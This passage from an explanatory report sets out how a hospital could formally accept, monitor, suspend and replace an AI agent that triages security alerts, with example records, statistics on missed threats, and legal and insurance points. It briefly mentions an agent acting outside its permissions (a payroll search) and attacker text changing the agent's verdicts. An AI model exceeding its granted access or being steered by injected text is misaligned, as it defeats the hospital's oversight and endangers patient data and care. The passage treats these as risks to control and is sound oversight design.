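This gives about 5, with a range of 1 to 15. The audits are less informative. They found no misses in 900 of the quarter's 27,600 closures, which rules out only totals above about 90 for the quarter, or 30 a month. The record should include both results because the seeded threats may have been easier to catch than real ones.

The hospital also needs to compare the agent with manual work. In the earlier comparison, analysts caught 76 of 100 threats with the agent and 64 by choosing the most suspicious items themselves. The two methods would catch equally many threats if the agent's recall were 80%, which here means about 24 missed threats a month. The seeded tests' estimated range for missed threats is entirely below 24, but the upper limit from the audits isn't. So the agent is probably better than manual work, but the hospital can't yet be sure.

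| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The agent closes some real threats, which could let an intruder steal patient records or interrupt care |
| Agent | Triage agent 2.3, model version of 14 September 2026, instruction set 41 |
| What it may do alone | Search the hospital's logs, add context, and close reported emails and vendor reports |
| What it may not do | Close items that match an indicator in the logs or involve a protected system, open outside links, or change detection rules |
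| Estimated misses | About 5 a month, with a range of 1 to 15, from 60 seeded threats; audits rule out only more than about 30 |
| Main doubts | Real threats may be harder to catch than the seeds, and auditors may overlook some |
| Comparison with manual work | Of every 100 threats, the team catches about 76 with the agent and 64 without it |
| Limit | The range from seeded tests must stay below 24 missed threats a month |
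| Fallback | Analysts read 5,000 items a month, in an order set by fixed rules |
| Owner | Chief operating officer, advised by the head of security |
| Valid | 1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027, unless suspended |

The details are invented, but a real record could be just as short, with the test results attached. The chief operating officer is a better owner than the SOC manager, who benefits from the time saved and has no authority to risk interrupting care. The owner should also control enough money to pay for the alternative, because otherwise they have no choice but to accept the risk.

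### What suspends the acceptance

NIST recommends that officials define events that call for an immediate review, in addition to scheduled reviews. A triage agent could go on closing real threats while the owner waited for a review meeting, so software should stop the relevant closures as soon as someone reports such an event. Only the owner should be able to restart them.

| Event | What stops | What the owner needs before restarting |
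|---|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or its tools change | All closures by the agent | Results from saved cases and new seeded tests |
| The agent misses a seed of a kind the owner fears most | Closures of that kind of item | An explanation, and a search for similar closures |
| The agent misses six seeds in a quarter | All closures by the agent | A new estimate within the limit |
| An attacker's text changes a verdict | Closures of items from that kind of source | Tests with reworded versions of the text, and a review of earlier closures |
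| The agent acts outside its permissions | All of the agent's access | An explanation of how the software allowed it, and a fix |
| Audits stop or a log source fails | Closures that depended on them | Working checks, and a review of items closed in the meantime |

A single missed seed shouldn't suspend the agent. An agent that misses 5% of threats would miss at least one of 20 monthly seeds in about 64% of months, so the hospital would be suspending it in most months. The table sets the threshold at six misses among a quarter's 60 seeds because the estimated range then extends just past 24 missed threats a month. An agent whose true miss rate is still 5% would reach six by chance in about 8% of quarters, which seems acceptable.

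If leaders have decided to tolerate errors in 1 or 2% of reversible actions, wrongly isolating one laptop shouldn't be on the list of mistakes that suspend the agent.

An action outside the agent's permission calls for the strictest response, because it means the limits around the agent have failed. The hospital should define permission by what the record allows rather than by what the agent's account can technically do, so that the payroll search Patel describes would count as a violation.

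Model changes will probably be the most common event. ISO/IEC requires a new risk assessment both when significant changes are proposed and when they happen. If the vendor gives notice, the hospital can test the new model before the switch, and the owner can sign a new record without interruption.

### Working without the agent

ISO/IEC also expects organisations to plan how they will keep information secure during a disruption, and to test that their systems are ready. The hospital's plan should start with how many items analysts can read a day. If 10,000 items arrive over 21 working days, about 476 arrive each day, and the analysts can read about 238 of them. After five days without the agent, nearly 1,200 items would be unread.

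Once the agent was working again, the analysts would have 800 escalations and 300 audited closures to read each month. They would have time for about 3,900 other items a month, so they could clear the backlog in a little over six working days.

This works only if the hospital has kept its analysts. If it had halved the team to save money, the remaining analysts could read only a quarter of the items that arrive. An organisation in that position may find it very hard to suspend a failing agent, however clear the acceptance record is.

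At the rates in the example, the hospital would miss about 12 more threats a month if it switched the agent off, even with a full team. After a model change, the hospital could instead let the agent keep ranking items but not close them, and have analysts read the 5,000 ranked highest. After a successful injection, the ranking could be wrong too, so fixed rules should set the order, for example by putting log matches and protected systems first.

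The hospital might instead go back to the previous model, whose test results still apply if nothing else has changed. It should check beforehand that the vendor will keep that version available. It should also rehearse the fallback, perhaps by stopping the agent from closing items for one day each quarter and counting how many the analysts get through.

### What law, contracts and insurance can shift

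A customer that buys the agent as a cloud service still owns the risk. NIST's shorter form of approval for shared services, called an authorization to use, requires an official at the customer to sign a risk acceptance statement. That official has the same responsibility as one who approves a system the customer runs itself. NIST also expects the customer to make sure it gets the information it needs from the vendor.

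Article 20 of the European Union's NIS2 directive requires the management bodies of the organisations it covers, which include many healthcare providers, to approve their organisation's cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must ensure that these bodies can be held liable when the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. The details depend on national law, which may treat public hospitals differently. A board could probably let an executive sign the record for one agent, but it would still have to oversee the measures as a whole.

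A contract can shift some of the cost to the vendor, but software vendors commonly cap their liability, often at an amount based on the fees paid. Suppose the hospital pays $100,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees. If a missed threat leads to an intrusion that costs $4 million, the hospital bears at least $3.9 million, and it would have to show that the vendor was liable to recover the rest. A missed threat may not breach the contract if the vendor never promised a level of recall.

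The hospital may gain more from terms that help it prevent harm. It could ask for notice before a model change, continued access to the old version, full logs, and a quick warning when an attack succeeds against another customer. ISO/IEC requires organisations to agree security requirements with their suppliers and to monitor changes in the service.

Insurance can cover some costs of an attack, but Quinn and colleagues point out that it can't restore customers' trust. They describe a company that faces a 10% chance each year that a natural disaster will cut its communications and cost it $1.5 million. Insurance would cost $150,000 a year, the same as the expected annual loss. Burying the cables would cost $250,000 once, so managers choose that instead. The hospital could compare an insurance premium with the cost of another analyst in the same way.

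Cyber insurance policies may also exclude AI-related losses, or require safeguards that the agent has replaced. Before signing the acceptance record, the owner should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy would pay if an agent had closed the first alert about an attack. Even a policy that covered all of the hospital's losses would not undo any harm to patients.

### When to refuse

Sometimes the right response is to avoid the risk, because the worst outcome matters more than the average. Quinn and colleagues describe a manufacturer whose board forbids connecting its production systems to any other network. The expected loss from an attack is $370,000, but the board acts because the chief executive won't accept any risk to customers' trust.

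Suppose the hospital faces one attack a year on the system that controls its infusion pumps, and its agent misses 5% of such attacks. Over five years, the agent has about a 23% chance of missing at least one. If a separate safeguard stops 90% of the attacks that the agent misses, the chance that at least one succeeds in that period falls to about 2.5%.

The calculation holds only if the safeguard is independent, meaning it would work even if the agent closed every alert. A barrier between the pumps and the rest of the network or a detector that calls an engineer directly might qualify. A second agent might not qualify, because it could make the same mistake.

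If even one miss would be intolerable and no independent safeguard exists, the owner should not let the agent close those alerts. This follows David C's advice that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The agent could still flag alerts for analysts, as long as people read every alert.

But people miss threats too, as Bono's control group did. If the hospital can't tolerate a single miss, it will have to build the missing safeguard or disconnect the pumps, as well as give the alerts back to analysts.
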